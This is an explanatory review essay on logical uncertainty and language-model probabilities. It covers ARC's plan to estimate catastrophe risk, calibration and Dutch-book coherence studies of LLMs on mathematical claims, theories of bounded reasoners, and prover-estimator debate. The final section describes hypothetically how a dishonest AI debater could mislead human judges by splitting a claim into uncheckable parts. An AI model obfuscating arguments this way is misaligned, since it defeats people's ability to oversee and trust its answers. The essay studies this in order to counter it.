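*A Mike's-Eye View* describes ARC's plan to monitor a model's training and turn the structure that forms into advice for a mechanistic estimator. ARC would then use the estimator to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which *A Mike's-Eye View* describes as the most neglected part. A related proposal, to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

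The update also explicitly connects this work to logical uncertainty. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated. The researcher defines a subjective probability as the best guess about an empirical or logical fact that a smart gambler with limited computing power would make. Such a gambler might give a 52% chance that a certain party wins the next election and a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even, and see no correlation between the two. But the gambler might see a positive correlation between two unproved conjectures in computer science, P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, though the researcher grants that reasonable people can disagree about its size.

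Logical induction uses such gamblers only to test a reasoner's probabilities. ARC instead uses the gambler's own odds as the probabilities, but it has no formal account of how a gambler should set them. It judges the resulting estimates by comparing them with sampling, and so far it has done this mainly where the weights, clauses or planes are random.

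## Are language models' probabilities on mathematical claims calibrated and coherent?

A language model will give a probability for almost any mathematical claim, including unproved conjectures. We can't tell from any theory of logical uncertainty whether to trust these probabilities, so researchers have to test them. In a 2026 test on open problems, a leading model's probabilities ranked the problems better than chance but were about six times too high. Models also give different probabilities to the same claim when it is reworded, although the evidence comes from questions about things like capitals and mountains, not mathematics.

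### Getting a number from a model

Suppose we want a model's probability that 8,051 is prime. (It is 83 × 97, so the right answer is 0.) We can look up the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next token. We can ask it for a percentage. Or we can have it work through the problem ten times and count how often it concludes that 8,051 is prime. These methods might give 40%, 5% and 20%.

The probability a model assigns to "yes", the percentage it writes, and the agreement among its sampled answers can differ because they come from different computations. The probability of "yes" comes from a single step, before the model has written any working. A written percentage is generated as text and need not match the token probabilities. Agreement among samples measures how often the model repeats an answer, so a model that makes the same error every time will show full agreement on a wrong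 answer.

Small technical details can also make token probabilities unreliable. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes several such failures. In one, the Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the model's answers. In another, answers to numbered multiple-choice questions barely correlated with answers to the same questions in other formats.

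Researchers also have to decide which event the probability refers to. A mathematician might give the Riemann hypothesis a 95% chance of being true and herself almost no chance of proving it. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models that write out long reasoning before answering, makes a related distinction. Before the reasoning, the model's confidence should reflect whether it can solve the question, and afterwards, whether its particular answer is correct.

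Two papers from 2022 started much of this work. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using a set of arithmetic questions called CalibratedMath. Saurav Kadavath and his co-authors asked models how likely their own answers were to be true, and trained them to predict which questions they could answer. Both papers found that models have some information about what they can and cannot answer. Later studies found that the confidence models express is usually much higher than their accuracy.

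### Overconfidence on open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures, each with its estimated probability, at least 50%, of settling the conjecture in one or two focused sessions. It then worked on them until September 1, with web search, computer calculations and several instances running in parallel. The researchers formalised every solution in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but some of the harder proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express.

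The researchers dropped 13 of the problems. The model or mathematicians had solved eight of them before the model gave its probabilities, and the other five had flawed statements. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved 9.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
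| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), was 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant 10% about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

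The model's ranking of the problems was more useful. In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability. Of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, 4 were solved, compared with 5 of the other 70. But five of the nine solved problems came from two groups of closely related problems, so the results are weaker evidence for the ranking than nine unrelated successes would be.

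Choosing problems by their stated probability does not explain the overconfidence, because a calibrated model's probabilities should match its success rate at every level. However, having to produce a hundred problems rated at 50% or more may have led the model to inflate its estimates. The test also covers only one model in one field. The main limitation is that it concerns whether the model can solve a conjecture, not whether the conjecture is true. A model could badly misjudge its own abilities and still give sensible probabilities that conjectures are true.

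### The effect of longer reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's probabilities improve as it reasons for longer, as we might expect given that thinking alone can resolve logical uncertainty. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improves over the course of a model's reasoning, but that forcing the model to continue does not necessarily improve it further. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that, on two sets of difficult exam questions, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. The drop in confidence was especially clear in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

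*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that reasoning made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident when judging how confident experts were in various statements about the climate. The model was overconfident by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On a second dataset, about causes of cancer, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

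These results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the model or the researchers chose the length of the reasoning. A model that chooses for itself will probably write more on harder questions, so long reasoning can accompany wrong answers without causing them. In the climate test, the researchers set the budget, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the worse results. But that finding may not carry over to mathematics, because reasoning can settle a mathematical claim if it ends in a proof, while reasoning alone cannot reveal how confident climate scientists are. A useful test would be to ask a model for the probability of the same mathematical claim at several points in its reasoning and compare each answer with the truth.

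### Testing coherence without answers

Researchers can test coherence on open conjectures because coherence tests, unlike calibration tests, don't need claims with known answers. Suppose we ask a model for the probabilities of 100 conjectures and of their negations. Exactly half of the 200 claims are true, so calibrated probabilities must average 50%. If the model's average were 65%, we would know it was 15 points too high without knowing which conjectures are true. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) studies this link between coherence and calibration.

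In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths showed that language models break basic rules of probability when they answer related questions. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and his co-authors checked whether models' forecasts were consistent with each other in selected ways. They measured each violation by arbitrage, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts (a Dutch book). They also showed that an incoherent set of forecasts can be corrected so that it scores better on average, whatever the outcomes.

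Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, went further by finding the largest sure profit that a set of probabilities allows. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that one can build from those ranges, such as "the return falls in the first or second range". Each question went to the model in a separate session. An arbitrageur then bets an amount b_i on each event i at the model's probability p_i, where a negative amount is a bet against the event. Her sure profit is

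max over bets with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes of Σ b_i (M_i − p_i) ],

where M_i is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it does not. The limit on total bets is necessary because otherwise she could multiply any profit by making larger bets. The result also equals the smallest amount ε such that changing every probability by at most ε could make the whole set coherent.

In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. The arbitrageur buys a third of a share in each of the smaller ranges and sells a third of a share in the combined one. The payoffs cancel whatever happens to the stock, so she keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

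The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was close to coherent on these simple questions, since a profit of 0.002 means that changes of a fifth of a percentage point would be enough to make its probabilities coherent.

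Andrews and Sarkar then looked at what made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding questions that linked two stocks or two days raised the profit, and the model was still less coherent on linked questions when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also raised the profit, the most harmful by about a factor of ten. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts. When the model saw all 14 questions together, the profit fell almost to zero.

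The last result suggests that the model can give probabilities consistent with the logical relations between claims when it sees the claims together, but often fails to when it sees them separately. Someone can write out all the related claims about stock returns, but in mathematics nobody knows all the relations that matter, and finding them is often the hard part. MIRI wanted a reasoner that would notice relations between claims before it could settle them, and a test built on obvious relations provides little evidence of that ability.

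### One claim at two prices

A model that gives the same claim different probabilities in different wordings can be Dutch-booked on that claim alone. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes this case among its Dutch-book tests for AI agents. Dragonevskiy argues that training on text can itself cause this inconsistency.

His example has two authors who each write half of a collection of texts. The first always asserts a claim φ, and the second always denies it. The first uses style A 70% of the time and style B 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give φ a probability of 0.7 after a prompt in style A and 0.3 after a prompt in style B, because those are the chances that the first author is writing.

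A trader can buy a share in φ for 30 cents in style B and sell one for 70 cents in style A. If φ is true, she receives $1 for the share she bought and owes $1 on the one she sold. If φ is false, both are worthless. Either way, she keeps 40 cents, so Dragonevskiy's theorem gives a sure profit of 0.40. But his measure of exploitability, like that of Andrews and Sarkar, limits the total stake to one share, so the trader can buy only half a share and sell only half a share, for a profit of 0.20. His experiments use the halved figure.

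One could defend the model by arguing that style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's wording is not evidence about whether φ is true. This is a good reply for an assistant, which should give the same answer to a question however it is worded, but not for a program whose task is to continue a text. The theorem also covers only training to predict text, and companies train their assistants further afterward.

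Dragonevskiy tested four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on claims about capitals, heights, lengths, ages and invented objects. He had decided in advance to close the project if the median profit from bets within one question format was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024, so by his own rule there was too little incoherence to matter.

He then found larger profits when he compared a yes/no question in Russian with a true/false question in English. The average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.02 and 0.07 for two models with 3 billion parameters, and 0.06 for the largest. He looked for this pattern after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

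The largest model was least coherent on questions whose answers it probably did not know. The median profit from bets on a claim and its negation or paraphrase was close to zero for capitals, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths (the maximum is 0.5). If this pattern is general, probabilities on open conjectures should be among the least coherent.

### Training against a trader

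Dragonevskiy also tried to remove the incoherence through training. During training, a trader searched for the most profitable bet against the smallest model, either on a claim and its negation or on one claim in two formats. The model's penalty equalled the trader's profit. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

In two of the four runs, however, the model's probabilities stopped tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy found that the model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Both patterns are coherent, so the trader could not make money from either.

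A logical inductor cannot stay in either state, because its traders can also profit from wrong frequencies. Dragonevskiy's traders make only bets that are certain to profit whatever the answer turns out to be, so his training needs something else to push the probabilities towards the truth.

He added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers. Over ten more runs, the median profit on negations was 0.0015 and the average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.282 and 0.116 over ten runs of ordinary training on the same facts. The model trained against the trader was about as accurate on new facts as the ordinarily trained model (85% against 83%), and eight of its ten runs avoided collapse by his standard. Without the trader, the new penalty lowered the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats.

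In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the trader and had to learn which of eight bets were worth making. Four were genuine and four were fake bets that paired unrelated claims, and the network wasn't told which were which. The share of its money that it put on the genuine bets rose from about 50% to about 75%. This is a modest step towards a trader that discovers logical relations, because the network was given each relation as one of its options.

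The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed. The untrained version of that model also shows that a low profit can be misleading. Its incoherence within a single format was almost zero, but it was also nearly certain about most claims. Probabilities that are all 0 or 1 can be perfectly coherent however often they are wrong. So part of the apparent improvement in larger models may be overconfidence, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges.

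This training would be simple to apply to negations and rewordings of mathematical claims. The penalty for wrong probabilities would be harder to apply because it requires known answers. Proved theorems could supply those answers, but a model that has already read the theorems would get little practice at judging claims whose answers it hasn't seen.

### How trained models compare with logical inductors

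A language model can estimate the probability of a mathematical claim in seconds or minutes, but no theorem guarantees how good the estimate is. Logical inductors have such guarantees, though only in the limit, and are too slow to run.

| Property | Logical inductor | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Its probabilities become coherent in the limit | Its probabilities can change with wording and context; training has reduced this in small models |
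| Calibration | It learns the frequencies of claims that efficient traders can exploit | On open conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues found an average forecast of 62% and a success rate of 10% |
| Learning from proofs | Each new proof can change its later probabilities | A proof in the prompt can change the answer in that session; lasting change needs more training |
| Probabilities about itself | It learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately | It ranked its chances of success better than chance but greatly overestimated them |
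| Guarantee | No efficient trader makes unbounded profit at bounded risk, but there is no deadline | None |

A logical inductor receives every proof from its deductive process, whereas a language model depends on its training data and on what it finds in a search. As a result, the model in the conjecture study listed five problems as open when mathematicians had already published solutions to them. It correctly listed a sixth problem as solved.

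Logical inductors and language models can be compared less directly on their probabilities about themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Logical Induction* that an inductor learns to estimate the probability it currently assigns to a claim, while the conjecture study concerns what a model will manage to prove. A language model may not even have a single current probability for a claim. If one prompt produces 0.7 and another 0.3, we first have to decide which counts as the model's probability.

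### Uncertainty from limited computation

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to give honest probabilities from the start. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. It sets out requirements for such a system but does not give a finished algorithm.

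The predictor's training data would separate facts from what people say. In Dragonevskiy's example, the data would record that one author asserted φ and the other denied it, and the truth of φ would be a separate unknown. The predictor could then answer a question about φ without imitating either author.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a chosen prior on all the data. The prior and the data determine the posterior probability of any statement, but computing it exactly takes too much work. The predictor can therefore be uncertain for two reasons. The data may not settle a question, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a certain day, so the posterior itself is between 0 and 1. Or the predictor may not have done enough computation to find the posterior.

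Bengio and colleagues make logical uncertainty explicit with statements about the posterior. For example, "the posterior probability of rain is below 0.4" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false, although rain itself is an empirical matter. A predictor with unlimited computing power would give the claim a probability of 0 or 1, but a real one will give something in between, which they attribute to limited computational resources.

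A system can make decisions with an imperfect predictor by leaving a margin for error. Suppose the predictor's estimates are within 0.05 of the posterior with high probability. If it gives 0.3, the posterior is very probably between 0.25 and 0.35. A system that has to keep the risk of some harm below 0.4 can act on that estimate, but it should hold back if the estimate is 0.38, because the posterior could then be above 0.4.

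The predictor could also reduce its uncertainty by reasoning. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. For a mathematical conjecture, these might sketch a proof, and a good sketch could justify more confidence than an immediate guess. The system can average its answer over several sketches.

The proposal does not explain how to get good probabilities with a fixed amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work. Their condition of "epistemic caution" rules out some false certainty. At one setting, a predictor fails if it assigns more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. A predictor that assigns 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi passes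 this test, but so does one that assigns 50% to each. Their main safety theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little computation.

### Newly settled conjectures as a test

AI systems settled a number of open mathematical problems in 2026. Researchers could ask a model that predates these results how likely each conjecture was to be true, then compare its probabilities with the outcomes. MIRI's 2016 paper on delayed feedback dealt with this kind of situation, in which answers arrive long after the predictions.

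Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, offer a better starting point than famous results, which leave out the failed attempts. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, drew 200 at random and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only the ones that were still unresolved. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the conjectures and proofs of 55. A new instance of the same model reviewed these solutions and accepted 84% of them, but no experts checked them.

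Some of the counterexamples also exploit careless wording. The models refuted one conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another with a graph that has a single point. The mathematicians who posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. If an earlier model had given one of these conjectures an 80% chance of being true, it would be unfair to count that as a mistake without deciding whether the probability was for the conjecture as written or as intended. Khaitan and colleagues dropped two problems from their main analysis for a similar reason.

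A harder problem is that the conjectures settled first are not typical. In the first round, the models in the study by Jenne and colleagues proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs, so only 40% of the apparently settled conjectures were true. In the third round, they proposed 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs, or 65% true. A model with well-calibrated probabilities for all 200 conjectures could look overconfident on the first batch because easy counterexamples turn up early.

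A fair test would fix the list of conjectures in advance, record the probabilities before anyone attempts the conjectures, and keep track of those that remain open. The conjecture study in geometric analysis did most of this for the chance of solving a problem, not the chance that a conjecture is true. Jenne and colleagues' dataset already includes an older model's ratings of how feasible it is to solve each conjecture in the near term, which others could compare with the results. To test probabilities of truth, researchers could start with the 75 conjectures that all three models left unresolved. They could ask current models for the probability of each conjecture and its negation in several wordings, which would test coherence immediately, and then check calibration as mathematicians settle the conjectures.

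## Which theories of bounded reasoners followed logical induction?

Tests on settled conjectures can measure how good a model's probabilities are, but finding out how good they could be for a reasoner with the same computing power would take a theory of bounded reasoners, which have limited time and memory. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that logical induction falls short of this because it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

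No later theory has filled both gaps. Most address a narrower problem, such as repeated choices or questions drawn at random from a known distribution, and some offer guarantees that hold at a finite time. Some build on logical induction, while others come from complexity theory, cryptography and research on fairness.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

A logical inductor has beliefs but no rule for acting on them, and the obvious rule is subject to the five-and-ten problem. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a theory of choice directly. Their agent faces a new decision each day, picks one option from a finite list, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no value to the options the agent didn't take, so it needs no logical counterfactuals. The agent aims for a high reward today and ignores effects on later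 days.

Each day the agent also estimates its reward. It takes advice from hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. The hypotheses might be all programs that run within some time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate forever. For any margin, however small, the average of its estimates minus its rewards eventually stays below that margin.
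- It has evidence against every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have followed its advice on a set of test days. The total of reward minus promise on those test days must fall without limit, as measured on the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Meeting both conditions is much harder than meeting either one alone. An agent could meet the condition on overestimating by always expecting 0, or the condition on testing by always expecting 1, since no promise can be higher.

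Suppose that each day the agent chooses between a sure payment, which is 0.4 on some days and 0.6 on others, and a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi on day t. Assume that no program with the agent's computing power can predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields the promised amount, so the agent can never gather evidence against it. The agent's estimate can therefore fall below the sure payment on only finitely many days.

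Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average over any long set of test days, so this hypothesis also builds a good record. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. So in the long run the agent must expect at least about 0.5 on the days when the sure payment is 0.4, and at least 0.6 on the other days. Since it cannot overestimate forever, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when the sure payment is 0.4 and the sure payment when it is 0.6, on all but a vanishing share of days.

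Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's advice and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit bet loses 0.4 on average each time it wins at that price, so it soon has too little wealth to outbid the others.

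Every hypothesis also receives a small daily allowance, so that a run of bad luck cannot exclude it forever. Hypothesis number i might get 1/(n × i²) on day n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, but the daily total across all hypotheses shrinks to zero.

The agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance, which with this formula is less than 24 after a million days. The algorithm therefore limits overestimation at every finite time, although the two conditions concern only the long run. But the algorithm may take a very long time to test a good hypothesis fairly. With this formula, the tenth hypothesis on the list takes about 10^43 days to accumulate an allowance of 1.

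The agent has to run slightly longer than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. Logical inductors have to run longer than their traders for a similar reason, but the factor by which this agent's runtime exceeds that of its hypotheses can grow as slowly as one likes.

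These agents avoid the five-and-ten problem when they face it every day. The agent receives the reward predicted by the hypothesis that recommends the $10, so it learns to take the $10 nearly every time. In the version for logical inductors, a trader could keep betting that the $10 was worthless because the agent never took it. Here, a hypothesis that predicts a low reward can't prevent the agent from testing one that predicts a high reward.

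A harder problem offers two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward the best option would have given. In this problem, a deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 every day, whichever option it chooses.

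Trying to minimise regret can reduce what an agent earns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between options A and B in which both pay more if the agent is likely to choose A, and B never pays less than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 and one that always chooses B earns 0.25, but only the agent that chooses B has no regret.

Their result on games is that two of these agents who play each other every day can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone with a fixed action. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each can guarantee 0.2 by defecting, so the theorem allows them to cooperate nearly every day. This is surprising because each agent considers only that day's reward, and defecting gives a higher reward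 that day whatever the other agent does.

The proof depends on when the agents test hypotheses. They might cooperate on 95% of days and always expect a reward of 0.5. On the remaining days, one agent tests hypotheses that predict a reward above 0.5 while the other defects. The agent testing "defect and get 1" then gets only 0.2 each time, so it has grounds to reject that hypothesis. It never finds out that it would have received 1 by defecting on a day when the other agent cooperated.

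The theorem shows only that agents can cooperate while meeting the two conditions. Agents that defect almost every day can meet them too. The cooperation also depends on tests that are unlike ordinary days, the same weakness Demski and Garrabrant found in agents that learn by random exploration.

The theory, which Demski helped to write, takes its limited hypotheses and its concern with self-reference partly from logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with some pseudo-random choices could be used to build one of their agents. They leave open whether stronger conditions would also give coherent probabilities. They say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture.

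### Best guesses for a distribution of questions

An agent can get practical odds for some mathematical questions by treating each one as a random draw from a large collection. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) gives the example of a friend who sees a car with the number 7614829 and offers 10-to-1 odds that the number is composite. About 6.3% of numbers near that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to 0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) Taking the bet is worthwhile if that chance is above about 9%, so it is a good bet, although the number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099).

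To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. For each k, a distribution D_k supplies random questions, with larger k usually meaning longer ones. A program P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where the average is over questions from D_k and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in k. Kosoy also studies versions with a larger allowed error. An optimal program can still be very inaccurate. If the question is about a bit that a secure cryptographic function hides, a program that always answers 1/2 is optimal.

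These estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are calibrated, the estimates for two mutually exclusive claims sum to the estimate that either is true, and the estimates for certain unrelated claims multiply to give the estimate that both are true. Two optimal estimators for the same problem also give nearly the same answers on average.

But some problems have no optimal estimator. Kosoy proves that one exists, under a weaker standard of error, for problems where a program can quickly generate random questions together with their answers. For instance, finding the last digit of the smaller prime factor of a very large number is hard, but picking two primes and multiplying them is easy. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error to estimate the answer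 to the new question. For other problems, an estimator may need a short hint for each k, and that hint may be impossible to compute.

Another theorem concerns questions like "what if this false claim were true?" If no efficient program can confidently tell that the claim is false, then under Kosoy's conditions the estimates of what follows from it are nearly unique, even when it is false. This gives a partial account of logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't help with claims that the reasoner has already refuted.

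The paper appeared in August 2016, a month before *Logical Induction*, and grew out of average-case complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs. A later version added Alexander Appel as a co-author. The theory sets a clear standard for a question like the one about the car. It gives less guidance on a famous conjecture, because someone must first decide which distribution the conjecture came from.

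Kosoy then turned to worlds too complicated for a reasoner to model in full. A Bayesian forecaster assumes that one of its hypotheses describes everything it will observe. *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) allowed hypotheses that describe only part of it. For example, an incomplete model might specify that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Kosoy represented such a model as a set of probability distributions, and adapted the traders of logical induction to build a forecaster whose predictions come to agree with any true model on its list.

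Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to choices. The agent picks the action whose worst expected result, across the distributions in the set, is highest. If its model puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, it assigns a value of 30 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 40 cents to a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The basic theory lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world but doesn't limit how long the agent may think, so it deals with logical uncertainty only indirectly.

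### Changing beliefs without certain evidence

Demski had wanted to keep the Bayesian rule for changing beliefs in his work on trolls, but in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* he argued for dropping the requirement that beliefs change only by conditioning on evidence. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who described a person looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She comes to think the cloth is probably green, but she has not become certain of any statement that she could condition on.

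Mathematicians often revise their probabilities without proving anything. Suppose a mathematician gives a lemma a 60% chance of being true, and a conjecture a 90% chance if the lemma holds and 30% if it doesn't. Her probability for the conjecture is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. After an afternoon's thought, she has no proof, but the lemma looks more natural, so she raises its probability to 80%. Under Jeffrey's rule, which keeps the two conditional probabilities fixed, her probability for the conjecture rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%.

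This doesn't make every change of mind reasonable. If someone could foresee that her probability would rise from 66% to 78% by evening, he could pay her 66 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the conjecture is true, then sell it back to her for 78 cents. Her current probability should already reflect any change that she can predict. Logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of this requirement, because efficient traders would otherwise exploit predictable changes in price.

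Demski's essay defends reasoners like these on philosophical grounds and doesn't propose a new algorithm. It limits the authority of a single rule and leaves limits on computing time to logical induction. It also weakens his earlier reason for preferring the untrollable prior, which was that the prior updated by conditioning.

### Predictions that must pass every efficient test

Computer scientists reached a similar idea through work on algorithmic fairness, as *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains. A model that predicts loan repayment can be calibrated overall but still underestimate one group's chance of repaying and overestimate another's. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection.

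The same problem arises when predicting which numbers are prime. Someone who gives every number near a million a 7% chance of being prime is calibrated overall. But about 14% of the odd numbers there are prime and none of the even ones are, so her predictions are not multicalibrated if the groups include the odd numbers.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, described good predictions in terms of tests that try to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. A predictor p gives each case i a probability p(i). A test A receives a case with either its real outcome or a fake one, which comes from tossing a coin that lands on "yes" with probability p(i). The predictor passes if, for every test A in a chosen class,

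|Pr[A outputs 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A outputs 1 on fake outcomes]| ≤ ε.

One test outputs 1 when a number is even and its outcome is "prime". For numbers near a million, it never outputs 1 on real outcomes but does so about 3.5% of the time on fake outcomes drawn from the 7% predictor, so the predictor fails for ε = 0.01.

If half the correct answers are yes and half are no, and no efficient program can tell which are which, a predictor that always gives 1/2 passes every efficient test. This explains the usual answer about distant digits of pi without assuming that the digits are random, only that efficient programs can't predict them.

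The strength of the guarantee depends on what information the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see only patients and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient. If it sees the predictions, passing its tests is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related collection of groups. A more powerful board could run the program on patients it chooses, or read the program's code.

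If the tests see no more than the predictions for the sampled cases, a predictor circuit of size O(s/ε²) can pass all tests of size s, however complicated the real process is. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 times the size of a test, up to a constant factor. If the tests can also query the predictor or read its code, the known constructions are far larger. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that some of this extra size is unavoidable.

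A test that detects a predictor's errors can often be turned into a trading strategy. In the prime example, a trader could sell $1 tickets on even numbers for 7 cents each and never have to pay out. The main difference is that these guarantees specify an error and a circuit size, which the logical induction criterion does not. But they assume a fixed distribution of cases. They also don't require probabilities for related claims to be consistent with each other, as a logical inductor's must eventually be.

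The theory arose separately from logical induction. Dwork and colleagues present it as an application of ideas from cryptography and complexity theory and link it to decades of statistical work on forecasting. Applying it to open conjectures would also require enough similar claims with known answers to build the predictor.

### Probabilities on the parts of an argument

Outcome indistinguishability also gives a way to handle arguments whose parts nobody can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI debate, a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge. In earlier versions of debate, one system splits its answer into smaller claims, an opponent attacks one of them, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left.

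A dishonest system can defeat this method by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose N is the product of two huge primes, and the system claims that N is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both systems that N is composite, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor N, which neither can do.

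In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits the question into claims, and her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives them probabilities without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that claim in turn, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim that a person judges. At each step, Bob's probabilities for the new claims imply a probability for the claim that was split. Alice gains if his earlier probability differs from this one in the direction she said, and loses if it differs in the other direction.

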